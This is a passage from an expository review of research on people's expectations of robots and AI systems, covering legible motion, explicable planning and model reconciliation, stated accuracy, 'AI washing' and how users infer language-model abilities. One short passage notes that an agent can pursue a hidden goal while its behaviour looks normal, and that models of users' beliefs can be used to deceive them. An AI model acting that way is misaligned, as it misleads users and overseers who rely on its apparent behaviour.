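Motion alone helped people see when the robot was yielding, but not when it wasn't, perhaps because people can notice a robot slowing down, whereas one that keeps its speed might still be about to slow. The vibration removed this ambiguity. It had much less effect on effort, since paths were only slightly shorter than with motion alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trust ratings rose steeply, but they came from a single question put to 12 people.

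Che and colleagues' robot slowed down earlier than the baseline robot because its model predicted that people would then go first, not because it was programmed to be legible. How well this worked depended on the person. Bold participants soon learned that the robot would slow down for them. Timid ones hung back, and because the robot responded to their position, it sometimes didn't slow down even when they had priority.

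The planner also penalised each signal, so it often sent none when one party was clearly going to arrive first. The researchers examined false signals only in their model of human behaviour. In one case, the robot signals that it will go first and then slows down to yield, and the model predicts that the person believes the signal at first but changes her mind as the robot slows. This mistake is fairly safe because the person expects the robot to go first. The pedestrians in Leeds made the opposite mistake when they stepped out in front of a car with a false yielding light, and they realised too late that it was not yielding.

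Explicit signals also did better in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), in which 210 people watched videos of a four-legged robot and predicted which of six actions it would take next. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was about 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. The speech and text named the action, as in "TURNING LEFT", so their success mainly shows that people understood and believed the words. The videos also enlarged the display, so someone walking past a real robot might not see it as well.

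Body movements tripled accuracy but, more surprisingly, slightly lowered average confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. People who had seen no signal were usually wrong, even though they were fairly confident.

### Conforming or explaining

When a robot reaches for an object, its planner can often assume that people expect a short path. For a longer plan, people's expectations depend on what they think the robot knows and can do. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives the example of a robot that searches for injured people after a disaster while a commander directs it from elsewhere. The robot and commander start with the same map, but the robot finds that debris blocks the shortest route. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, or take the best remaining route and tell her about the debris.

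The theory describes this choice with two models. The robot's model, $M_R$, contains its beliefs about its surroundings, its goals, and the actions it can take. The human's model of the robot, $M_H$, contains what the human thinks those are. It is the user's mental model in a form that a planner can compute with. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of a plan $\pi$ according to a model $M$, and let $\pi^*$ be the robot's best plan according to $M_R$. If another plan has a lower cost according to $M_H$, the robot's choice will puzzle the human.

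Explicable behaviour avoids this by changing the plan. The robot chooses a plan whose cost according to $M_H$ is as close as possible to the lowest cost in that model, even if the plan costs more according to $M_R$. (This is close to what Dragan and colleagues call predictable motion.)

Model reconciliation keeps the plan and changes the human's model. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes $\mathcal{E}$ that makes its plan look best:

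$$C(\pi^*, M_H + \mathcal{E}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_H + \mathcal{E})$$

The robot could list every difference between the two models, but most would probably be irrelevant to the plan. It could instead correct only the facts about actions in the plan, but this may not be enough. If the commander learns that a side door is open, she will see that the robot can use it, but she will still wonder why it isn't using the main corridor unless she also learns that the corridor is blocked.

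Suppose the user of a delivery robot expects it to take a 14-minute route and does not know about a 10-minute shortcut. If explaining the shortcut takes 2 minutes, the total is 12 minutes, so the robot should explain and take the shortcut. If explaining takes 6 minutes, the total is 16 minutes, so it should take the expected route. The break-even point is 4 minutes, which is the time the shortcut saves. The time counted for explaining should include the user's as well as the robot's.

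The robot may also be able to compromise. Suppose the 6 consists of 2 for explaining that a lift works and 4 for explaining that a corridor is open, and that a third route uses only the lift and costs 11. Explaining the lift and taking this route costs 13, which is better than 14 or 16. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on balancing communication and behaviour in this way.

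### How people used the explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas with maps of an imaginary rescue site. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and justified its routes by marking changes on a teammate's faulty map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the minimal explanation that the theory prescribes. So people can give minimal explanations, but don't seem to by default. Many also added written comments. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

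In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a mistake, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, even on maps where it only showed that the route would work, so they weren't just assuming that any explained route was the best. The explanations were always accurate, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a false one.

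The study also shows how much conforming to people's expectations can raise a plan's cost. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 map changes. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required explaining one change, and fully expected plans had a cost of 16 and required no explanation. If explaining each change adds $e$ to the cost, the totals are $5.5 + 2.5e$, $8.5 + e$ and 16. The robot should follow its own best plan if $e$ is below 2, compromise if it is between 2 and 7.5, and do what people expect if it is above 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from partly different maps.

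### Choosing what to announce

A robot can also announce its plan before anyone is puzzled, but reading out every step takes time. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) presents a method for choosing which steps to announce first. The method starts from an estimate of the plans the user thinks possible, then picks the steps that best distinguish the robot's actual plan from the others.

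In the simplest case, the user considers four plans equally likely. Announcing a step that appears in all four gives her no information. A step that appears in two halves the possibilities and gives her one bit, while a step that appears only in the real plan identifies it and gives her two bits. The method treats announcing a step that isn't in the real plan as infinitely uninformative, so it never selects one.

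Persiani and Hellström tested whether people can guess a robot's goal sooner if they hear the most informative steps of its plan first. They asked ten people to guess which of three goals a warehouse robot was pursuing. In the normal order, one plan began "I will navigate to the central corridor", which reveals little about the goal. With the most informative steps first, it began "I will grab a red circle". People who heard the steps in that order were right 85% of the time after 20% of the plan, or about two steps. To do as well, people needed half of the plan when the steps were in reverse order and almost all of it when they were in the normal order.

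Much of this advantage comes from announcing the steps that achieve the goal, so the robot might do nearly as well by simply stating its goal. A user who already knows the goal needs to hear about something else. In the earlier example of an agent that frees up disk space, she knows why it is deleting files, and needs to know that it will delete her project. (Software agents that announce their plans face this problem all the time.)

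### Whether the robot knows what people expect

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of the human's model, which the experimenters largely supplied. In the rescue study, the researchers drew both maps. Persiani and Hellström assumed that the user knew exactly how the robot plans and was unsure only about its goal and circumstances.

A robot and a commander may start with the same map, as in Kambhampati's example, but outside an experiment the robot's copy of her map goes out of date as soon as she hears something from somebody else. Kambhampati suggests that a robot could also learn a person's model from past interactions. Researchers have tried learning such models from the feedback of many people, but Chakraborti and colleagues question in their survey how useful the results are for individuals, whose expectations of a complex task can differ greatly. In the HERB study, five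 people had five different expectations of a single reach, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to complex tasks.

Knowing what someone believes is also not enough to know what she expects. In the rescue study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, since a mistake lowered the score much more than asking for an explanation did. But people also plan routes imperfectly, and almost all of the work in the survey assumed perfectly rational observers.

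An explanation is often the safer choice when the robot is unsure of the user's model. Suppose the user in the route example already knows about the shortcut, but the robot's estimate of her model leaves it out. If the robot takes the route it thinks she expects, it spends 14 instead of 10 and puzzles her. If it explains the shortcut instead, it wastes only 2 telling her something she already knew. Kambhampati also describes explanations that work for several people with different models, and a robot could use the same approach for one person whose model is uncertain.

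### False beliefs left in place

A robot that acts as expected avoids surprising the user but doesn't correct the user's mistaken beliefs. For example, if it takes the expected route instead of a shortcut the user doesn't know about, the user will still believe there is no shortcut. In a rescue, the commander might then send paramedics the long way round.

Part of the answer is to count the later benefits of an explanation. In the route example, explaining at a cost of 6 was not worthwhile for one trip. But if the user wants the same delivery tomorrow, explaining once and taking the shortcut twice costs 26, less than the 28 for taking the expected route twice. The robot would have to predict which of her beliefs will matter later, though, and it may not be able to do this well.

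Minimal explanations have a milder form of the same problem, because they leave uncorrected any false belief that doesn't affect the current plan. A later explanation can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the robot tells the commander that a side passage is open, which makes its first route look best. Later, to explain a different route, it tells her that a tunnel is open too. The first route now looks like a mistake, because she doesn't know that debris blocks the branch of the tunnel that the robot would have needed. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a type of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later, but they did not test it.

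The user may even be wrong about the agent's goal. The survey notes that an agent can achieve the goal the user expects while pursuing a different one, so its behaviour looks normal. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the same models of what people believe can be used to deceive them. Users can check a false explanation, but they have no reason to check behaviour that fits their expectations.

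A robot that acts as expected can leave a user's mistaken beliefs about it uncorrected. This hardly matters when the belief is about a robot vacuum cleaner's route around a sofa, but it matters more when the belief is about what the robot can do. For example, a commander whose robot has always taken the ramp, as she expected, may not find out that it can't climb stairs until debris blocks the ramp.

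## Stated accuracy and product descriptions before first use

Someone could have told the commander before the rescue that her robot can't climb stairs. Companies often have this opportunity, because most people read or hear something about an AI product before they use it, such as an advert, a web page or a setup screen. A product's name can also raise expectations, as with driver-assistance systems. New users have no experience of their own to weigh against what they're told.

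### An email assistant that was right half the time

Early research on setting expectations came largely from marketing, where experimenters often misdescribed a product and then measured how satisfied people were with it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tried accurate descriptions instead. They built a scheduling assistant into a copy of Microsoft Outlook's inbox. It highlighted sentences it identified as meeting requests, and users could click one to get a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. People in pretests expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most users.

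Three designs were meant to prepare people for the assistant's mistakes. An accuracy indicator showed a half-filled gauge labeled 50%. An example-based explanation listed four sentences and how the assistant classified each, including a probable mistake about "Can we discuss in the morning?" A slider let people choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

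In the first study, 116 people tried the assistant on four emails and then saw one or more of these designs. The explanation raised people's ratings of how well they understood the assistant from 5.4 to 5.9 out of 7, though the study didn't test their actual understanding. The slider raised their sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6. People who saw the accuracy indicator expected the assistant to be right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who didn't.

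The indicator lowered people's expectations, but they discounted it heavily. Those who saw it had expected 77%, and being told that the true figure was 50% moved them only a third of the way there. In the arithmetic used earlier for the phone's owner, a person whose prior belief counts as ten observations would end up at 68% if she gave the statement a weight of five.

In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant were wrong in half of their verdicts, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed requests.

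| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests highlighted | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
| Other emails highlighted | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as users perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance after use (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer fewer false alarms, as designers commonly assumed, but people preferred the assistant that raised more false alarms and missed fewer requests. The researchers think this is because missed requests take more effort to correct. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but if the assistant misses a request, she has to spot it herself and type in the date and time. They don't expect this preference to hold for every product. Users of a film recommender, for example, may never notice the good films it fails to suggest.

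The counts in the table suggest two other reasons. People with the version that missed requests had more meetings to deal with (13 instead of 7) and had to schedule more without help (8 instead of 2). The question about accuracy may also have favoured the version with false alarms. Its scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meeting", which sounds like a question about the share of requests found. The version with false alarms found 71% of requests, exactly the average accuracy its users reported. A bare "50% accurate" is ambiguous in the same way, since users can't tell from it which kind of error to watch for.

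Preparing people raised acceptance only for the version of the assistant that missed requests, where it averaged 5.2 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 4.6 among those who had seen none. The slider had the clearest benefit. The evidence for the accuracy indicator was weaker, and the explanation had no significant effect. The researchers had set the assistant's errors in advance, so the slider seems to have made people more forgiving without giving them control over those errors. None of the designs made people faster or more accurate at handling their email.

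### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

A user may read that an assistant is 90% accurate and then see it fail. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied how people combine a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. Participants guessed whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

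In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this for 40 dates. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others got no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four made the same predictions for the 40 dates, so every participant saw the same advice. After 20 dates, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

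Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. The differences between the groups shrank by roughly half, which is less than these percentages suggest because they are based on squared differences.

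A user who accepted the stated figures would have changed her estimates much less. The researchers had tested each model on 500 people. If she had known this and added the 20 new results, 16 of them correct, her estimate would have been 466/520, or just under 90%, for the "90%" model and 316/520, or about 61%, for the "60%" model. The gap between the two would hardly have shrunk. But this assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, and Yin and colleagues point out that data from real use often differ from test data. The phone's owner has good reason to give results from her own phone more weight than a company's tests.

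In the second experiment, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. If it then got all of the first 20 dates right, those who had read 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. If it got only 55% right, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, with stated figures of 50% and 90%. This time, the stated figure still affected how much people relied on the model after they saw it score 55%. The observed accuracy also affected their reliance, whichever figure they had read.

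Participants in the first experiment generally relied on the model more after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues' best explanation is that people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten it. However, when a model described as 90% accurate scored 55%, even people who had scored lower did not rely on it significantly more. The researchers suggest that people attempt a task themselves before using a model for it, so that they know how much help they need.

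Showing people an accuracy figure can also change which advice they use, even when their general expectations of accuracy don't. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. When they saw accuracy figures, they made more use of the more accurate sources, whatever the type.

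### Overselling and underselling the same model

Most chatbot users never see a score like the one in the speed-dating experiment. They ask for a letter or a joke and judge the result themselves. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) tested how descriptions affect people in this situation. Each of their 162 American participants used one of six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and three Claude models of increasing capability.

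Participants first saw a web page introducing a model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third (the "oversold" group), it described a better model from the same family, and for the rest (the "undersold" group), a weaker one. Participants then used their actual model to try to reproduce a picture, to write a message applying for a sales job, and to make up funny phrases from sets of initials.

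The table shows how each group rated its model before using it, and how well the model later met the group's expectations on two of the tasks. On the expectations scale, 1 means the model fell short, 2 means it met expectations and 3 means it exceeded them.

| Group | Usefulness and ease, before use (1 to 5) | Intelligence, before use (1 to 7) | Expectations met, picture | Expectations met, initials |
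|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| Accurate description | 4.05 | 5.33 | 1.56 | 1.98 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | 1.69 | 2.37 |

Underselling changed people's expectations of the model's intelligence more than overselling did. The oversold group's rating was barely above that of the group given an accurate description, while the undersold group's was half a point below it. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. With a correction for the six comparisons between groups, the difference in intelligence ratings between the oversold and undersold groups remains significant (p rises from 0.0009 to about 0.005), but the difference in usefulness ratings does not (p rises from 0.029 to about 0.17).

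The paper is also inconsistent about whether the web page came before or after the first questionnaire. Its description of the procedure puts the questionnaire first, in which case the page could not have caused these differences. The rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference in intelligence ratings this large, so the description is probably badly worded.

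After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained. They don't test whether this remaining gap could be due to chance, and the study may have been too small to tell. If half of each original gap remained and people's ratings varied as much as before, neither difference would be statistically significant with 54 people per group. The study shows that three tasks moved people towards a more accurate view, but the evidence that a gap persisted is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

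The descriptions also changed how people worked, mainly on the task with the initials. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, and often just demanded another attempt. Undersold participants wrote longer messages, took more time between them and built more on the model's suggestions. The oversold group's final phrases were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group and 0.15 for people given an accurate description. The initials task was the most open-ended and came last for every participant, so the effect could come from the type of task or from the time people had spent with the model.

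The quality of the results followed the real model instead of the description. GPT-5 graded each submission, and moving up one level of model capability raised the overall grade by 0.44 standard deviations. The estimated effect of the description was about a third as large and not statistically significant, though a study of this size can't rule out a modest effect. The grades were also noisy. GPT-5's grades correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), and the raters' grades correlated about as weakly with one another. For work done with the GPT models, GPT-5's agreement with the raters could have been due to chance.

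The noise matters for the paper's main conclusion, that people "are still rating the pitch, not the product". People rated a model higher if it had met their expectations (a standardised effect of about 0.5) or if they had grown more confident in working with it (0.36 to 0.47). The graded quality of their work had almost no effect (−0.01 and 0.11), but poor measurement of quality would weaken any link between quality and ratings. The other measures are opinions that the same people gave in the same session, so we should expect some link between them. People still seem to rate a model partly against what they expected.

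### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Some companies sell "AI-assisted" computer mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested the effect of such a label when the product stays the same. The 28 participants, mostly students in technical fields, clicked on targets with the same ordinary office mouse in three conditions. In one, they knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed AI was predicting and correcting their movements. In the third, they believed AI was also using signals such as their heart rate, and they rested one hand on a fake sensor. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the deception more convincing.

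| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

The label raised expectations by two points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change any other measure. The lower usability score for the mouse with the biosensor was statistically significant in one test but not in the one better suited to the data. A sample of 28 is too small to detect slight effects, but the combined score for speed and accuracy differed by only about 1%. The effect on expectations may be somewhat inflated, because the question asked people how they would perform "compared to the other configurations" just after the experimenter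 had described the supposed AI.

Other experiments with sham AI have had mixed results. Von Felten and colleagues cite one in which people reacted faster when they believed AI was helping them. In another, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how much they used its advice.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people more sceptical of it at the start. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that participants with higher AI literacy began with somewhat higher expectations of the AI's accuracy, as did people who generally trusted automation. Two people who read the same description may therefore start with quite different expectations. Von Felten and colleagues worry that people who know little about AI will be the easiest to mislead, and they may be right about extreme claims.

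### Whether experience corrects a wrong description

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations* reports the most direct test of whether users given a wrong description soon find out the truth, which would prevent lasting harm. Its two experiments lasted two and four days. Participants used automation that was 75% reliable while also doing another task. An introduction had told them it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, and at first they expected whatever figure they had been given.

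After the first day, the estimates of people who had read the overstated figure of 90% no longer differed from the automation's true accuracy. But those who had read 60% underestimated it throughout both experiments. The groups differed little in how they used the automation, so the 60% group's underestimates don't seem to come from using it too little to discover how good it was.

A likelier explanation is that failures count for more than successes, as they did for most people in Guo and Yang's drone study. Suppose each failure counts as much as one and a half successes. In their model, trust in automation that is 75% reliable would then settle at 0.75/(0.75 + 0.375), or about 67%. Someone who started at 90% would eventually fall below 75%, while someone who started at 60% would never reach it. This can't be the full explanation, though, because over four days there was no sign that people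 who started at 90% had dropped below 75%.

The speed-dating experiments also suggest that a description can lose much of its effect when the model clearly falls short of it, but can keep influencing people when the model scores well. But these participants could learn how well the model performed unusually easily, because the experiment gave them its score as a percentage. A user who has to judge each result herself will usually learn more slowly.

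The mouse experiment shows how experience can seem to confirm a false description. In interviews, most participants said they had noticed some support from the AI. Some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster", and a few complained that it made them overshoot the target. Nobody suspected that there was no AI, even when the interviewer asked directly, although participants' usability ratings didn't favour the versions described as having it. Because the supposed benefit was so small and they had no score to check it against, they could easily mistake ordinary variation or practice for help from the AI.

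Feedback doesn't guarantee that trust will follow performance either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants used automation whose reliability changed during the experiment and received immediate feedback on how well they did with it. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but trust fell in both groups instead of following the changes in reliability.

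Experience is most likely to correct a description that promises too much, provided that users can tell when the agent has failed. The correction comes too late for someone whose first failure is expensive, such as a traveller whose assistant books the wrong flight. But people who read that an agent is worse than it is may go on underrating it for days, and outside an experiment they may not use it at all.

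Accurate descriptions can prevent some of these mistakes. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier research in which operators who knew a system's reliability trusted and relied on it more appropriately, while those without this information formed unrealistic expectations.

People can still be disappointed after reading an accurate description. In Morabito and colleagues' study, ratings also fell slightly among people whose web page described the right model, probably largely because of the picture task. Their model roughly met their expectations on the initials and exceeded them on the job application, but it fell well short on the picture. A separate program, DALL-E 3, drew the pictures for all six models, so people could learn almost nothing about how well this task would go from the page's scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Similarly, among users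 of the scheduling assistant that mostly missed requests, acceptance still fell by 0.3 points for those who had seen the accuracy indicator, compared with 0.8 for those who had seen nothing.

To avoid disappointing people, a company would do better to describe how its product performs on the tasks they will give it than to undersell it. The undersold group was pleasantly surprised by its model's work on the initials, but it had started out thinking the model less intelligent, and the automation experiments suggest that such low opinions can last. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* recommends showing people representative demonstrations or a few warm-up examples. The phone's owner would learn more from watching the assistant attempt ten typical orders, failures included, than from a high score for reasoning.

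## Assistants that state their abilities during use

A description that people read before using an assistant has to cover everything they might later ask for, and they may forget most of it before they need it. An assistant can instead mention an ability during the conversation, when the user needs it. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, using a spoken assistant that helps people find a recipe.

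### A recipe assistant that explains itself

Reimann and colleagues compared two versions of an assistant that filtered a recipe database by users' stated preferences, such as ingredients, diet or cooking time. When the basic version didn't understand something, it said so and asked the user to repeat it.

The explaining version gave users more information in three situations. If it recognised a request but couldn't act on it at that point in the conversation, it told the user what it had understood and what it had been expecting. If it couldn't make sense of the words, it referred to what it had heard and asked the user to rephrase, drawing on a list of its abilities that the researchers had written. If the user added three ingredients one at a time, it told them they could name several at once. It gave this tip only once, and never to users who had already named several together.

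One participant asked for pasta, said they were vegetarian and then said they liked cheese. The assistant accepted this and added, "You can specify multiple preferences at once." The participant followed the tip and asked for tomato-based sauces with basil. No recipe matched everything, so they had to withdraw a preference before they found a tomato pasta they wanted to cook.

Reimann and colleagues recruited 56 people and excluded four because of technical problems. Half of the remaining 52 used each version of the assistant. Each person had three conversations and, after each one, said whether the assistant had each of six abilities. It had four of them. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I do not know" 0, so total scores could run from −6 to 6.

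| Measure | Basic version | Explaining version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score, first conversation | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| Knowledge score, second conversation | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge score, third conversation | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| "I do not know" answers, first conversation (of 156) | 37 | 26 |
| "I do not know" answers, third conversation (of 156) | 16 | 13 |
| Words per utterance | 4.80 | 5.61 |

People who used the explaining version spoke in significantly longer sentences. Both groups' knowledge scores rose significantly over the three conversations. But the groups did not differ significantly after any conversation, either in their scores or in how they rated its quality.

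### How much the null result shows

This is weak evidence that the explanations taught people nothing. Calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference after the third conversation runs from about −1.2 to +1.3 points. The basic group gained only 1.0 point between its first and third conversations, so the explanations could have helped as much as two extra conversations without the study detecting it.

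Reimann and colleagues say they chose the sample size to detect an effect of $d = 0.4$, meaning a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. With 26 people in each group, the chance of detecting an effect that small is only about 30%. Their 52 participants give the intended 80% chance for an effect twice as large. (The likely cause is that planning software for this kind of test asks for a different measure, $f$, which is half of $d$ when there are two groups.)

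The questionnaire also didn't ask about what people most obviously learned, which was to name several preferences at once. The researchers picked its six abilities from a list of 22 that doesn't include this one. They suggest that people may have learned the assistant's abilities without being aware of it, which would explain why they spoke differently but scored the same. The omission is a simpler explanation. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers study mental models with methods as different as interviews, drawings and prediction tests, which makes results hard to compare. A prediction test might well have found a difference here.

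The explaining version may even have misled people about what it could do. It used a language model to reword its replies to fit the conversation so far. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, it might filter only for carrots but still mention winter in its reply. It couldn't filter by season, which was one of the abilities on the questionnaire.

When participants explained their final ratings, about half of their reasons (148 of 294) were that they had or hadn't come across the ability. Another 16 were inferences from other abilities. For example, one participant reasoned that an assistant that could find recipes for a particular time of day should also be able to filter by season. Another participant had asked the assistant to read a recipe aloud and got no response, but wouldn't rule the ability out because the assistant might have misheard.

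### What people infer from one answer

Inferences like the one about seasons matter more with a language model, because people can ask it almost anything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

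For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would cause one, with an AUC of 0.81. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence in a model's answers about chemistry, but a wrong one would probably lower it.

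These inferences can make a stronger model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognizes the weaker model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. But a user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask the same number of questions about each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

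To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. For a single question, the score before normalisation is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the expected probability of a correct answer, and $\alpha$ is the cost of using a wrong answer relative to the benefit of using a right one. Using the model is worthwhile if $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When that threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models (0.569). When it was 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest (0.379), and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the highest (0.392).

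The likely reason is that people see GPT-4 answer more questions correctly, so they expect more of it, including on the questions it gets wrong. But the gap at the 99% threshold is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's beliefs, so the ranking alone isn't enough to establish the reversal.

People make wrong inferences because they treat the model's abilities as if they were a person's. Someone who can do multivariable calculus almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first, but a language model's skills needn't depend on each other like this. In one of the study's examples, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence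 that they aren't.

Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) tested the explanation directly with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's answers. They also lowered their estimates more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than a hard one.

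In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a problem. Humans solved 78% of an easy set and 23% of a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. Choosing humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% for always choosing the AI. After 60 choices with feedback, 34% of people still chose the AI for everything if it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% if the researchers presented it as a "black box".

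A newer paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts this work. In its experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people who saw the tool fail at easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who saw it fail at hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

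The bids also changed less than the success rates participants saw. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so their low bids may partly reflect doubts about their ability to do that well.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with unusual strengths and weaknesses if they can see the pattern clearly. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors were at one end. A calculator is an extreme example. It beats any human at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and nobody finds this confusing. If Anthis and colleagues are right, a capability statement could help by making clear what an AI can and can't do, even if users would never have guessed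 the pattern.

### Learning from results

Users of commercial agents mostly have to find out for themselves what the agents can and can't do. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two agents that can control a web browser, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. None of the participants had used such agents before. The researchers had deliberately chosen simple tasks, and participants generally managed them and were often impressed.

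But the interfaces gave few clues about what the agents could do, so users worked it out from the results. Many hesitated over their first prompt because they were unsure how much work it would set off. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Some gave only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote a long prompt to rule out every mistake. One person had expected to supply source material for the slides and was pleasantly surprised when the agent did the research itself.

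Users can also draw the wrong conclusions from an agent's results. Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. When Operator prompted one user to "take over" so that they could log in to Google Slides, the user thought they were supposed to make the slides and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much a clear statement would have helped, but a sentence explaining the request might have prevented this misunderstanding.

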